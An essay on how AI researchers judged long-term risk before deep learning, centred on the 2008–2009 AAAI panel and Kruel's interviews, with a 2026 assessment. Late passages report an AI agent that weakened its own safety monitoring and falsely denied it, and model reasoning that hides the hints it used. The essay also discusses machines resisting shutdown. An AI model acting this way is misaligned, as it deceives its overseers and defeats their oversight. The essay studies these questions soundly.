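# How AI researchers judged long-term risk before deep learning, and how their judgments have fared

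## AI research and its fears before 2012

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to get machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as planning a route, following speech or recognising a face. The name comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Between the early 1990s and about 2012, AI researchers and their professional bodies recorded their views on the field's long-term dangers. They discussed loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system whose actions matter. They also argued about software and robots that act without a person approving each step, and about whether to arm robots.

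Most of the AI researchers who wrote about long-term risk in this period thought a catastrophe very unlikely. A few called for safety research, a few expected machines to displace people altogether, and roboticists disagreed about weapons. All of them wrote before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI from about 2012. They knew a different kind of machine, and that shaped much of what they thought.

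### Rules and logic

The best-known founders of the field favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules a programmer has written. Planning was a central task. Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the 1960s, turned its sensor readings into a model of its surroundings, planned a series of actions in that model, and then tried to carry them out. Classical planning, the pure form of this task, is finding a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, given a complete and correct logical description of the world.

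Outside a toy setting nobody has such a description, and the possible sequences of actions multiply until the computer runs out of time and memory. So researchers at MIT worked with very simple worlds. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1971) answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and for decades students read its polite, correct dialogue in their textbooks. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Winograd later said that the dialogue followed a careful script and that the program never worked reliably, even in its simulated world.

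In the 1980s companies bought a narrower kind of AI called expert systems, each built from a few hundred rules that engineers had gathered by interviewing a human specialist. The showpiece was XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC and started with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other firms could afford that, and the market collapsed.

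### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a slump in funding for AI and in faith that it will work. Researchers coined the phrase during a boom. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a panel on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale sketched a worst case in which the startups fail, the big companies lose interest, the money dries up and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

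McDermott thought this unlikely, but on Haigh's account it was happening just as described by the end of the decade. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until around 1999. From 1995 to 2010, nobody won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in AI.

Many histories describe an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980, and attribute it to a scathing 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for a British research council. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), also in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main AI interest group in the United States almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories may have lost funding while the field grew.

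The founders of AI promised too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that this failure had a lasting effect on the field. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI, meaning AI about as good as people at most intellectual work, as a medium-term possibility. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. John McCarthy, another founder, told a journalist in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years".

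Roger Schank of Yale told the 1984 panel that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him a decade earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he now admitted, "It's been ten years. I haven't done them." At the same session M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, told the researchers that the public's fears were as strong as its inflated hopes, and urged them to get out in front of "this Frankenstein issue". Waldrop mostly meant lost jobs, surveillance and a regimented society, and did not raise the prospect of machines seizing control.

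### Statistics and three public victories

AI recovered from the slump mostly through probabilistic methods. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) traces the change to work in several places. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, developed Bayesian networks, which link uncertain beliefs to observations and update them as data arrive. Older systems had treated statements as simply true or false. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's speech group stopped writing grammar rules and used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gave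 special attention to probabilistic methods and soon became the standard textbook.

AI researchers' ambitions had shrunk by 1991, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." Brooks built insect-like machines that reacted directly to their surroundings, and later co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2005 he told Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, that he wanted to build machines with a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognise objects.

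The public saw how far AI had come in three events. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½. It relied on special-purpose chips that examined around 200 million positions a second. In October 2005 Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford, won a DARPA race through the Mojave Desert. According to the Stanford Racing Team, it covered the 132 miles in just under 6 hours 54 minutes and won a $2 million prize. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* by searching millions of documents for phrases that statistically resembled the clue.

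None of these three systems could do anything outside its own task, so a researcher who found the talk of thinking machines overblown could cite them all as evidence. But Stanley's win also showed that people could be too pessimistic. No vehicle had finished the race the year before, as InternetNews noted in *Stanford's Stanley Wins Off-Road Prize*. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on autonomous vehicles in the 1970s, told the *New York Times* that after decades of disappointing experiments, many informed observers had expected the problems to "remain unsolved for many decades yet" (quoted in Usher 2005, *behind artificial intelligence*).

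Neural networks stayed at the edge of the field. A neural network is a web of simple units joined by adjustable weights, which a training program changes until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Elaine Rich dismissed the idea in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. A practical way to train networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, and bank machines used such networks to read cheques from 1996, but Haigh describes them as marginal until the 2010s. Neural network specialists held their own conferences and often avoided the label "AI". When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning researchers onto its programme committee, few were interested. A year later AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, easily beat every rival in an image-recognition contest.

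A well-read AI researcher in 2009 might have known little about the work that would soon transform the field. MIT News (2009) reported that many in the field felt they had spent much of the previous fifty years "wandering in the wilderness".

### The ideas they were answering

Researchers of this period who discussed dangerous machines were usually responding to someone else, often a novelist. Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell drew up the Laws of Robotics in 1940 as rules for the robots in Asimov's stories, not as a safety standard. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless obeying would cause such harm; and it must protect itself unless that would mean harm or disobedience. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as thought experiments and showed how often their plots depend on the laws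 going wrong. One robot, told to pull a bar "firmly", bends it and wrecks the controls. Another, which can read minds, tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. After that, Good wrote, people would never have to invent anything again, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good was warning that a plan to cut the power might fail, because the machine could recommend who should operate it.

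The singularity is a popular name for a sudden, radical change brought about by machines more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term widely known in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result. He did not expect Asimov's rules to prevent this, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build unrestricted ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a much more optimistic version, in which people merge with their machines and the singularity arrives in 2045.

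In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) might make humanity an endangered species. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he reasoned that a robot, microbe or molecular machine that copies itself can get out of control after a single release, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. These technologies also needed no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could misuse them. Joy called for "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, although he conceded that technologies with so many commercial uses would be far harder to police.

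The essay's discussion of AI itself was less developed. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work, because software was too fragile. He changed his mind when advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that computers could be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He took that to be enough for an intelligent robot and said little about how anyone would program it. After their field's experience with expert systems, working AI researchers were least likely to accept this part of his argument. Kurzweil (2000), taking the opposing side, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that the answer was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

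### Insiders and outsiders

The mainstream of the profession consisted of its scientific societies, university researchers and textbook authors. AAAI spoke for it most formally when it convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–2009. The futurists, who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, were outside the mainstream, as was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to studying the dangers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that the astronomer Martin Rees, himself worried about humanity's prospects, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

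The line between AI researchers and futurists was not sharp. Moravec held a post at one of the world's leading robotics centres and expected robots to succeed humanity. Futurists are also overrepresented in the written record. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of 65 collected forecasts of human-level AI to their circle, and contractors for the Singularity Institute, which had since been renamed, had collected the forecasts. Ordinary researchers who expected nothing dramatic had little reason to publish a date.

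### How to judge the predictions

Assessing any prediction from these years means asking whether it came true, whether the stated reason for it was sound, and whether someone could have judged better on the evidence available at the time.

Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late. But many early researchers had cared about chess because they believed that a program able to master it would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and they were wrong: Deep Blue's methods did little for speech or vision. Some people in Simon's day did know better. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce of Bell Labs, who was no computer expert, to their optimism, and he told them he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested at the same panel that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different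 type of computer.

Muehlhauser tried to work out which side he would have taken. He thought he might well have agreed with the optimists if he had read for under 15 hours and talked mostly to them, but that with more than 40 hours of reading he would probably have ended up near Shannon and Pierce. He admitted that he could not read the old arguments without knowing how the next fifty years turned out. Anyone who now looks back at 1995 or 2009 has the same problem.

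Predictions of catastrophe are harder to score. Suppose that in 2000 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period at 1 percent and another put it at 30 percent, the philosopher John Leslie's minimum for human extinction from all causes, which Joy cites. The first person therefore gave a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe, and the second gave 70 percent. If none occurs, a judge who began evenly divided between them should favour the first by only about 59 to 41. Most of these estimates also concerned machines that did not yet exist, and many covered periods that have decades left to run. A catastrophe would count heavily against the low estimate, but the absence of one so far does not confirm it.

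Joy's essay describes a clearer case, in which physicists worried before the first atomic test, in 1945, that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. The test did not ignite the air, but it probably would not have done so even if the true chance had been one in ten, so the physicists' grounds for confidence came from the calculation, not the outcome. AI researchers had no such calculation. They had only arguments about how fast machines would improve, what goals they would pursue and whether people would still be able to stop them, and evidence on those points has been coming in.

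## What the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, recruited two dozen colleagues for a panel to consider where their field was taking society. Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Peter Stone of the University of Texas, who were both on the panel, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that he meant it mostly as a conversation within the field.

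### The brief and the panellists

In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to respond to fears of losing control, separating myths from "potential realities", and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. The charge mentions Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and Asimov's Laws, so the panellists knew they had to address these ideas.

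The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Other members included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team that built the driverless car Stanley; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Andrew Ng, a rising figure in machine learning at Stanford; and Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who had been writing about AI since the 1970s. The panel included no prominent futurist, nobody from the Singularity Institute, and nobody from machine ethics, a small field whose members try to build moral reasoning into machines. Wallach and Allen, two of the leading writers on machine ethics, noted that field's absence at the time in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

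The panel split into three groups. David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led one on ethics and law. The groups talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

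On 15 July, the chairs and six panellists gave an hour's briefing, announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), at the field's main international conference. On 26 July, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The chairs' interim report did not come out until August, and its main message was that the scientists were not very worried.

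### Sceptical, but in favour of research

In their interim report of fewer than 2,000 words, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They classed both fears of killer robots and Kurzweil's hopes as "radical" views. They thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on such outcomes and overlooked the practical problems of putting AI to use.

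The panellists still wanted more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program, in the strict sense, means proving that it will follow a stated rule whatever input it receives. Engineers can do this for a circuit or a small piece of software. A robot in a street is much harder to verify, because a proof covers only the situations its author described, and the robot will meet others.

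*One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes this part of the discussion in more detail. The panel reviewed attempts to write modern, formal versions of Asimov's Laws. Horvitz thought that methods from theorem proving, decision theory and program verification could all contribute, and he asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help. He noted that progress on safe behaviour would be relevant to worries about losing control. The interim report does not make that connection and presents verification as a remedy for ordinary surprises.

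Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to tell its possible forms apart. The chairs expected technical work on this to improve understanding of its likelihood and risks. Yet in the next paragraph they passed on the group's advice to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

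Those two recommendations are hard to reconcile. It is reasonable to study an event that seems improbable, just as a doctor who believes a lump is harmless may still order a biopsy. But the doctor would normally wait for the result before telling the family to stop worrying. The panel proposed to reassure the public about an event that some of its own members thought the field had not yet defined.

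### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar is famous among scientists for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. The biologists had recently agreed to a moratorium on some of this work and needed to decide quickly how it could safely continue. Horvitz and Selman admitted that they chose the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also liked the symbolism. They hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'.

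They thought the resemblance ended there, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its researchers found somewhat disappointing. The chairs did see companies adopting AI faster, people relying more on automation, and software toolkits bringing sophisticated methods to developers outside research. But some panellists attributed the sense of urgency to non-experts, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

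In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the mood more bluntly. The panel had seen no great need for immediate action, and its members felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He also described a practical difference from 1975. The DNA experiments had posed a direct risk to laboratory workers and the public, and physical containment largely dealt with it. AI researchers had no equivalent of a sealed laboratory. Selman thought they might agree to ban a particular product, but that restricting the underlying general techniques, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

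The remark about graceful progress is the closest the interim report comes to giving a reason for its scepticism. The argument is that if AI improves slowly and steadily, researchers will see trouble coming and have time to deal with it. That was a reasonable inference from the field's history, and in 2009 most people who had lived through the collapse of expert systems would probably have accepted it. But it depends on progress staying slow, and Selman concedes in his slides that researchers did not anticipate the success of deep learning, which began to transform the field about three years later. The argument also addresses only timing. A machine that arrives in 2060 after decades of gradual improvement might be just as hard to control as one that arrives suddenly.

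### What the report leaves out

The interim report contains no probabilities, and the chairs attached no period to "low likelihood," so nobody can score the forecast. The phrase might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, over the next twenty years or all of the future.

The chairs also did not develop an argument for their scepticism. A sceptic about the intelligence explosion could hold that machines are very far from being able to do AI research. Another could accept that they will do it one day but expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, until progress stops. Someone else could expect very rapid improvement and still trust people to control the resulting machines. These positions rest on different evidence and call for different precautions. The chairs covered them all with one sentence about overall scepticism, and they grouped loss of control with the intelligence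 explosion, although people could lose control of a system that never improves itself.

The 25 eminent researchers did not explain their opinion, but it is still worth something. They knew better than futurists how often the systems of 2009 failed and why. That knowledge is a good guide to what such systems will do in the next few years, but it is less reliable for machines built on principles that nobody has found yet.

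It is also unclear how many of the 25 shared the opinion. The chairs reported no vote or survey, and they could have written "overall" even if a large minority disagreed. AAAI's next presidential panel on the field's future, convened in 2024, collected responses from 475 people in addition to the views of its 24 members, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

The panel left out some of what AAAI had promised. Tambe's group was first called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but its section of the interim report is headed "Shorter-Term Challenges" and gives no timings. McAllester's group originally had "Guidelines" in its name. The August heading omits the word, and the report contains no guidelines. AAAI's charge also listed socioeconomic issues, but the chairs did not mention jobs.

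A final report might have filled these gaps, but none seems to have appeared. The chairs wrote in August 2009 that it "has not yet been issued". *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a reprint in a book of essays about the singularity, repeats those words. Grosz and Stone described the panel in 2018 and referred readers to AAAI's web page for its findings. In 2026 that page still has only the chairs' report, the slides from the July briefing and a link to the *New York Times* article.

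Grosz summarised the findings for another conference in 2015, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, with a different emphasis. Her slides list "technical surprises" that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example, and mention differences of opinion within AI about loss of control. The 2009 text has no warning about surprises and barely hints at disagreement. Perhaps the panellists did discuss these things and the chairs left them out. But everyone in the field knew about deep learning by 2015, so that example, at least, may partly reflect hindsight.

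### A dissenter and some critics

At least one panellist, McAllester, disagreed, and he had chaired the group on loss of control. In late July 2009 he talked to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who wrote up the conversation on his blog. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he said it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually (Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*).

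McAllester expected two milestones. The first, which he called "operational sentience", was that people would be able to converse easily with computers. They would notice it first when automated help systems became truly helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second milestone, which would come after that, was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. He thought machines would need this second step before they could do everything people can. Fortnow was unconvinced because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a computer could have.

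McAllester's view does not strictly contradict the interim report. The panel might have meant only that no singularity was close, and Fortnow's post does not record McAllester predicting that people would lose control. Still, a member of the public who read about the "overall comfort of scientists" would hardly have guessed that the chairman of the relevant group thought a singularity was inevitable and possibly twenty years away. His first milestone, easy conversation with a computer, became an everyday experience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, thirteen years after he spoke. *AI Safety* (McAllester, 2024), a lecture for his course on deep learning, begins with the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

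Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the report's reassurance on different grounds. He was willing to grant that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but he asked which people would have it. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) argued that machines that do what their owners want could still cause mass unemployment, destroy privacy, destabilise financial markets and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. Hibbard also feared that the rich would buy larger artificial minds and use them to grow richer, until social mobility became impossible. The panel had looked at hostile uses of AI, mainly by criminals and foreign governments, but said far less about harm from AI that works as intended for lawful owners. Hibbard was right that keeping control of AI does not address this harm.

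The 2012 book includes two replies after the chairs' text. Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning at the University of Tennessee, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might well come soon and pointed to "deep machine learning" as a promising niche inspired by the brain. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was possible and then ask how long people would be able to steer it, how to keep it from hostile groups and how it would behave towards humans. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

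Arel picked out the right technique in the year AlexNet won its contest. His reason was weaker, because he expected the advance to come from studying the cortex. Selman later attributed the advance mainly to enormous increases in computing power and data, applied to ideas from the 1980s.

Vinge's reply was much friendlier than his 1993 essay would suggest. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it the single best way to secure a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would be drawn to the subject, mostly for happy reasons.

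### Rules for robots in Europe and Britain

European roboticists had taken up similar questions earlier but mostly avoided the long term. EURON, a network of European robotics laboratories, published its *Roboethics Roadmap* in 2006 after a workshop in Genoa. The roadmap, coordinated by the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, covered roughly the next ten years and dealt with the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Veruggio and his colleagues considered it premature to examine machines with consciousness, free will or emotions of their own. They declined to forecast the distant future, which was more cautious than the AAAI panel's decision to make a forecast and propose publicising it.

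In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for the arts and humanities, convened a group that wrote five *Principles of Robotics*. Boden took part, a year after Asilomar. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson did too, and *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, her account of a later debate, lists her as a co-author of the principles (Bryson 2013).

The British group discarded Asimov's approach of giving orders to robots, on the ground that the law has to bind the people who build and use them. One principle restricts robots designed to kill. The others amount to a kind of consumer protection:

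- People, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
- Robots are products, so their makers should use processes that ensure safety and security.
- Nobody should design a robot to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. It should be plain that it is a machine.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

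The British group assumed that people would control robots. Its principles assign responsibility for damage a robot does, but they include no method for stopping a robot that its owner cannot stop. They are still more definite than anything in the AAAI report. The group said what designers and owners should do, while Horvitz and Selman recommended further research on liability and on machines that display feelings.

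### The shorter-term list in 2026

The AAAI panel devoted much of its effort to nearer-term problems, and its judgments about them have held up well. I would credit this success somewhat cautiously, because the chairs gave no dates and a list of undated worries is hard to prove wrong. The details of what the panel said about each problem are a better test than the list of topics.

The panel was specific about malicious software. Horvitz and Selman described future malware that could study a person or an organisation for a long time, reason about what it learned and secretly do costly damage. They knew of no such attacks but urged research on defences before any evidence of them appeared. Horvitz later called this "criminal AI" and imagined programs that run experiments to improve their skills.

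AI-assisted attacks are now common. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in them since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*).

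The panel was right about the danger and right to want defences early, but less accurate about the form the attacks would take. It pictured a patient, secretive program. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. The chairs' passing remark about toolkits was more accurate, because many attackers combine automated tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download.

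The panel also wanted machines that could explain their "reasoning, goals, and uncertainties". Many current systems write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, but the text may not be a true account. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into test questions and examining the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned using the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Explanations of goals can be even less reliable. In October 2026 OpenAI described an AI agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The company said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

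Handing control between machine and person has proved as awkward as the panel feared. Horvitz gave the example of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for as long as it could, which hid the growing imbalance from the crew. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. Drivers now face a similar problem. In 2019 a man in Florida who was using Tesla's Autopilot looked down for a dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle.

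That crash also tested liability law, another item on the panel's list. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, found the driver two-thirds to blame and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay $243 million. Waltz's group had wondered whether existing law could cope with costly, unforeseen behaviour by a partly autonomous system. In this case it could, though it took six years, and having a driver to share the blame helped. Courts have much less experience with software agents that work unsupervised for hours.

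The most far-sighted question from Waltz's group was about machines that show emotion. The chairs asked what it would mean to have systems that "appear to care and nurture" when they have no such feelings. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had already been disturbed to find people confiding in ELIZA, his very simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. But there was still no large business in artificial companions in 2009, when the panel proposed bringing in psychologists, ethicists and legal scholars.

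Companies built the business first. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, was once valued at more than $1 billion. It was sued over the deaths of minors who used it, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, October 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Privacy, which the panel had put near the top of its research list, also became an issue in the bankruptcy when 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, November 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*).

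## Researchers who thought the danger imaginary or too remote

The AAAI panel reported that its members were sceptical but gave almost none of their reasons. Researchers who answered for themselves explained more. The largest collection of their answers was made by Alexander Kruel, an amateur who began emailing AI researchers in 2011 to ask about the risks of their work. He published the replies on LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky had started in 2009. Four arguments against worrying recur in the replies: intelligence is not a single quantity, machines have no ambitions of their own, the technology is too primitive to fear, and people will either take precautions or die of something else first.

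### How Kruel asked

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a later summary of the series, counts 37 interviewees. Kruel had no sampling method. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a Wikipedia entry, to people he found through keyword searches, and to anyone his readers suggested. In his standard email, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), he told recipients that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic position. He wrote to Marvin Minsky first and never heard back. Kruel spoke of asking many hundreds of people, so the 37 may be a small fraction of those he approached.

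They were also an odd mixture. AI Impacts sorted the 27 who gave enough detail about dates. Ten worked on artificial general intelligence, then a small field that aimed to build machines with broad, human-like ability, and 13 were other AI researchers.

Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies with the first batch of interviews, and most of them were refusals. One person wrote, "I am a roboticist and not a futurist". Another approved of asking experts for probabilities but felt too ill-informed to give any in public, and added that it might be different "in private in a bar".

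Kruel's questions were poorly worded at first. He asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", by which he meant any self-modifying general AI "that is not provably non-dangerous". Nobody knew how to prove an AI non-dangerous, so the definition covered every self-modifying general AI that anyone might build. Readers of the blog told him that the questions sounded loaded and might make researchers less receptive to the subject. He revised them as he went, replacing "human-level" intelligence with ability roughly as good as people's at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He changed a question about making AI "provably friendly" to one about how important it was to research the risks. He also limited the extinction question to 100 years after Kevin Korb of Monash University pointed out that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is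 1.

The answers therefore address several different questions, and they came from people willing to let strangers scrutinize their views. "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," one respondent said of the readers' comments.

### The answers on extinction

AI Impacts concluded that most of the respondents found extinction implausible. These are some of the shorter answers:

| Researcher | Position or field | Chance of extinction through AI |
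|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Knowledge representation | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
| Paul Cohen | University of Arizona | "near zero" |
| Nils Nilsson | Stanford University | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | University of Maryland | 0.001 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Sandia National Laboratories | Under 1% |
| Peter Gács | Theoretical computer science | Near 1% |
| Hector Levesque | Knowledge representation | "Low" |

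Finin's 0.001, if he meant a probability, is ten times Nilsson's figure of one in ten thousand, and Nilsson was speaking only of the current century ("Beyond that, who knows?"). Even a risk this small may still deserve attention. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a one in ten thousand chance of losing all of them is equivalent, on average, to 700,000 deaths.

Nilsson did not do this calculation, but his advice was consistent with it. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, and he recommended spending a "little more" on the problem immediately and increasing the amount as general AI came closer. The table lists both him and Hayes as sceptics about extinction, but Hayes thought there was nothing to study.

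### Intelligence is not one quantity

Hayes is known for describing, with John McCarthy, the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a logical machine about everything that an action leaves unchanged. He thought the phrase "human-level AI" had no meaning, so he refused to give Kruel a date for it. In his view, machines had long been superhuman in some respects and were subhuman, or simply non-human, in others. He wrote that intelligence, unlike sea level, cannot be read off a linear scale. He thought a self-driving car would not be an artificial person but would probably drive far better than one, because its attention would not wander. He also saw no reason to build an artificial person at great expense when real ones were "not in such short supply".

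Peter Bentley of University College London argued that all living things have evolved for the same length of time and cope well with the problems of their own niches, so in one sense they all have human-level intelligence. He thought a machine would come to resemble us only if it went through a similar evolutionary history. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* (2012), William Uther observed that robots could already drive roughly as well as people but could not clean up a child's messy bedroom.

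Rodney Brooks had made a related point in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), his contribution to a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden technological "big bang", because it was already evolving in symbiosis with people. If he was right, there will be no particular day when machines overtake us.

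These arguments are effective against one prediction, that a machine will rise along a single scale of intelligence, pass the human level and change everything. Futurists did predict this, and Hayes was right that they had no measurement to support it. But a machine needs only the relevant abilities to be dangerous. One that could write software, find the flaws in other people's software and talk its way past a security guard could be dangerous even if it failed with the bedroom.

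People noticed this problem at the time. A reader of the blog suggested asking about a system at least as good as people, "perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering and research, and Kruel later added that qualifier to his questions. Nilsson agreed with Hayes that intelligence has many components, so he instead estimated when machines would be able to do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. Cohen received a version of the questions that named particular abilities. He accepted the comparison, remarking that "it isn't hard to do better than humans", and still put the danger near zero, so his confidence must have rested on something other than doubts about the comparison.

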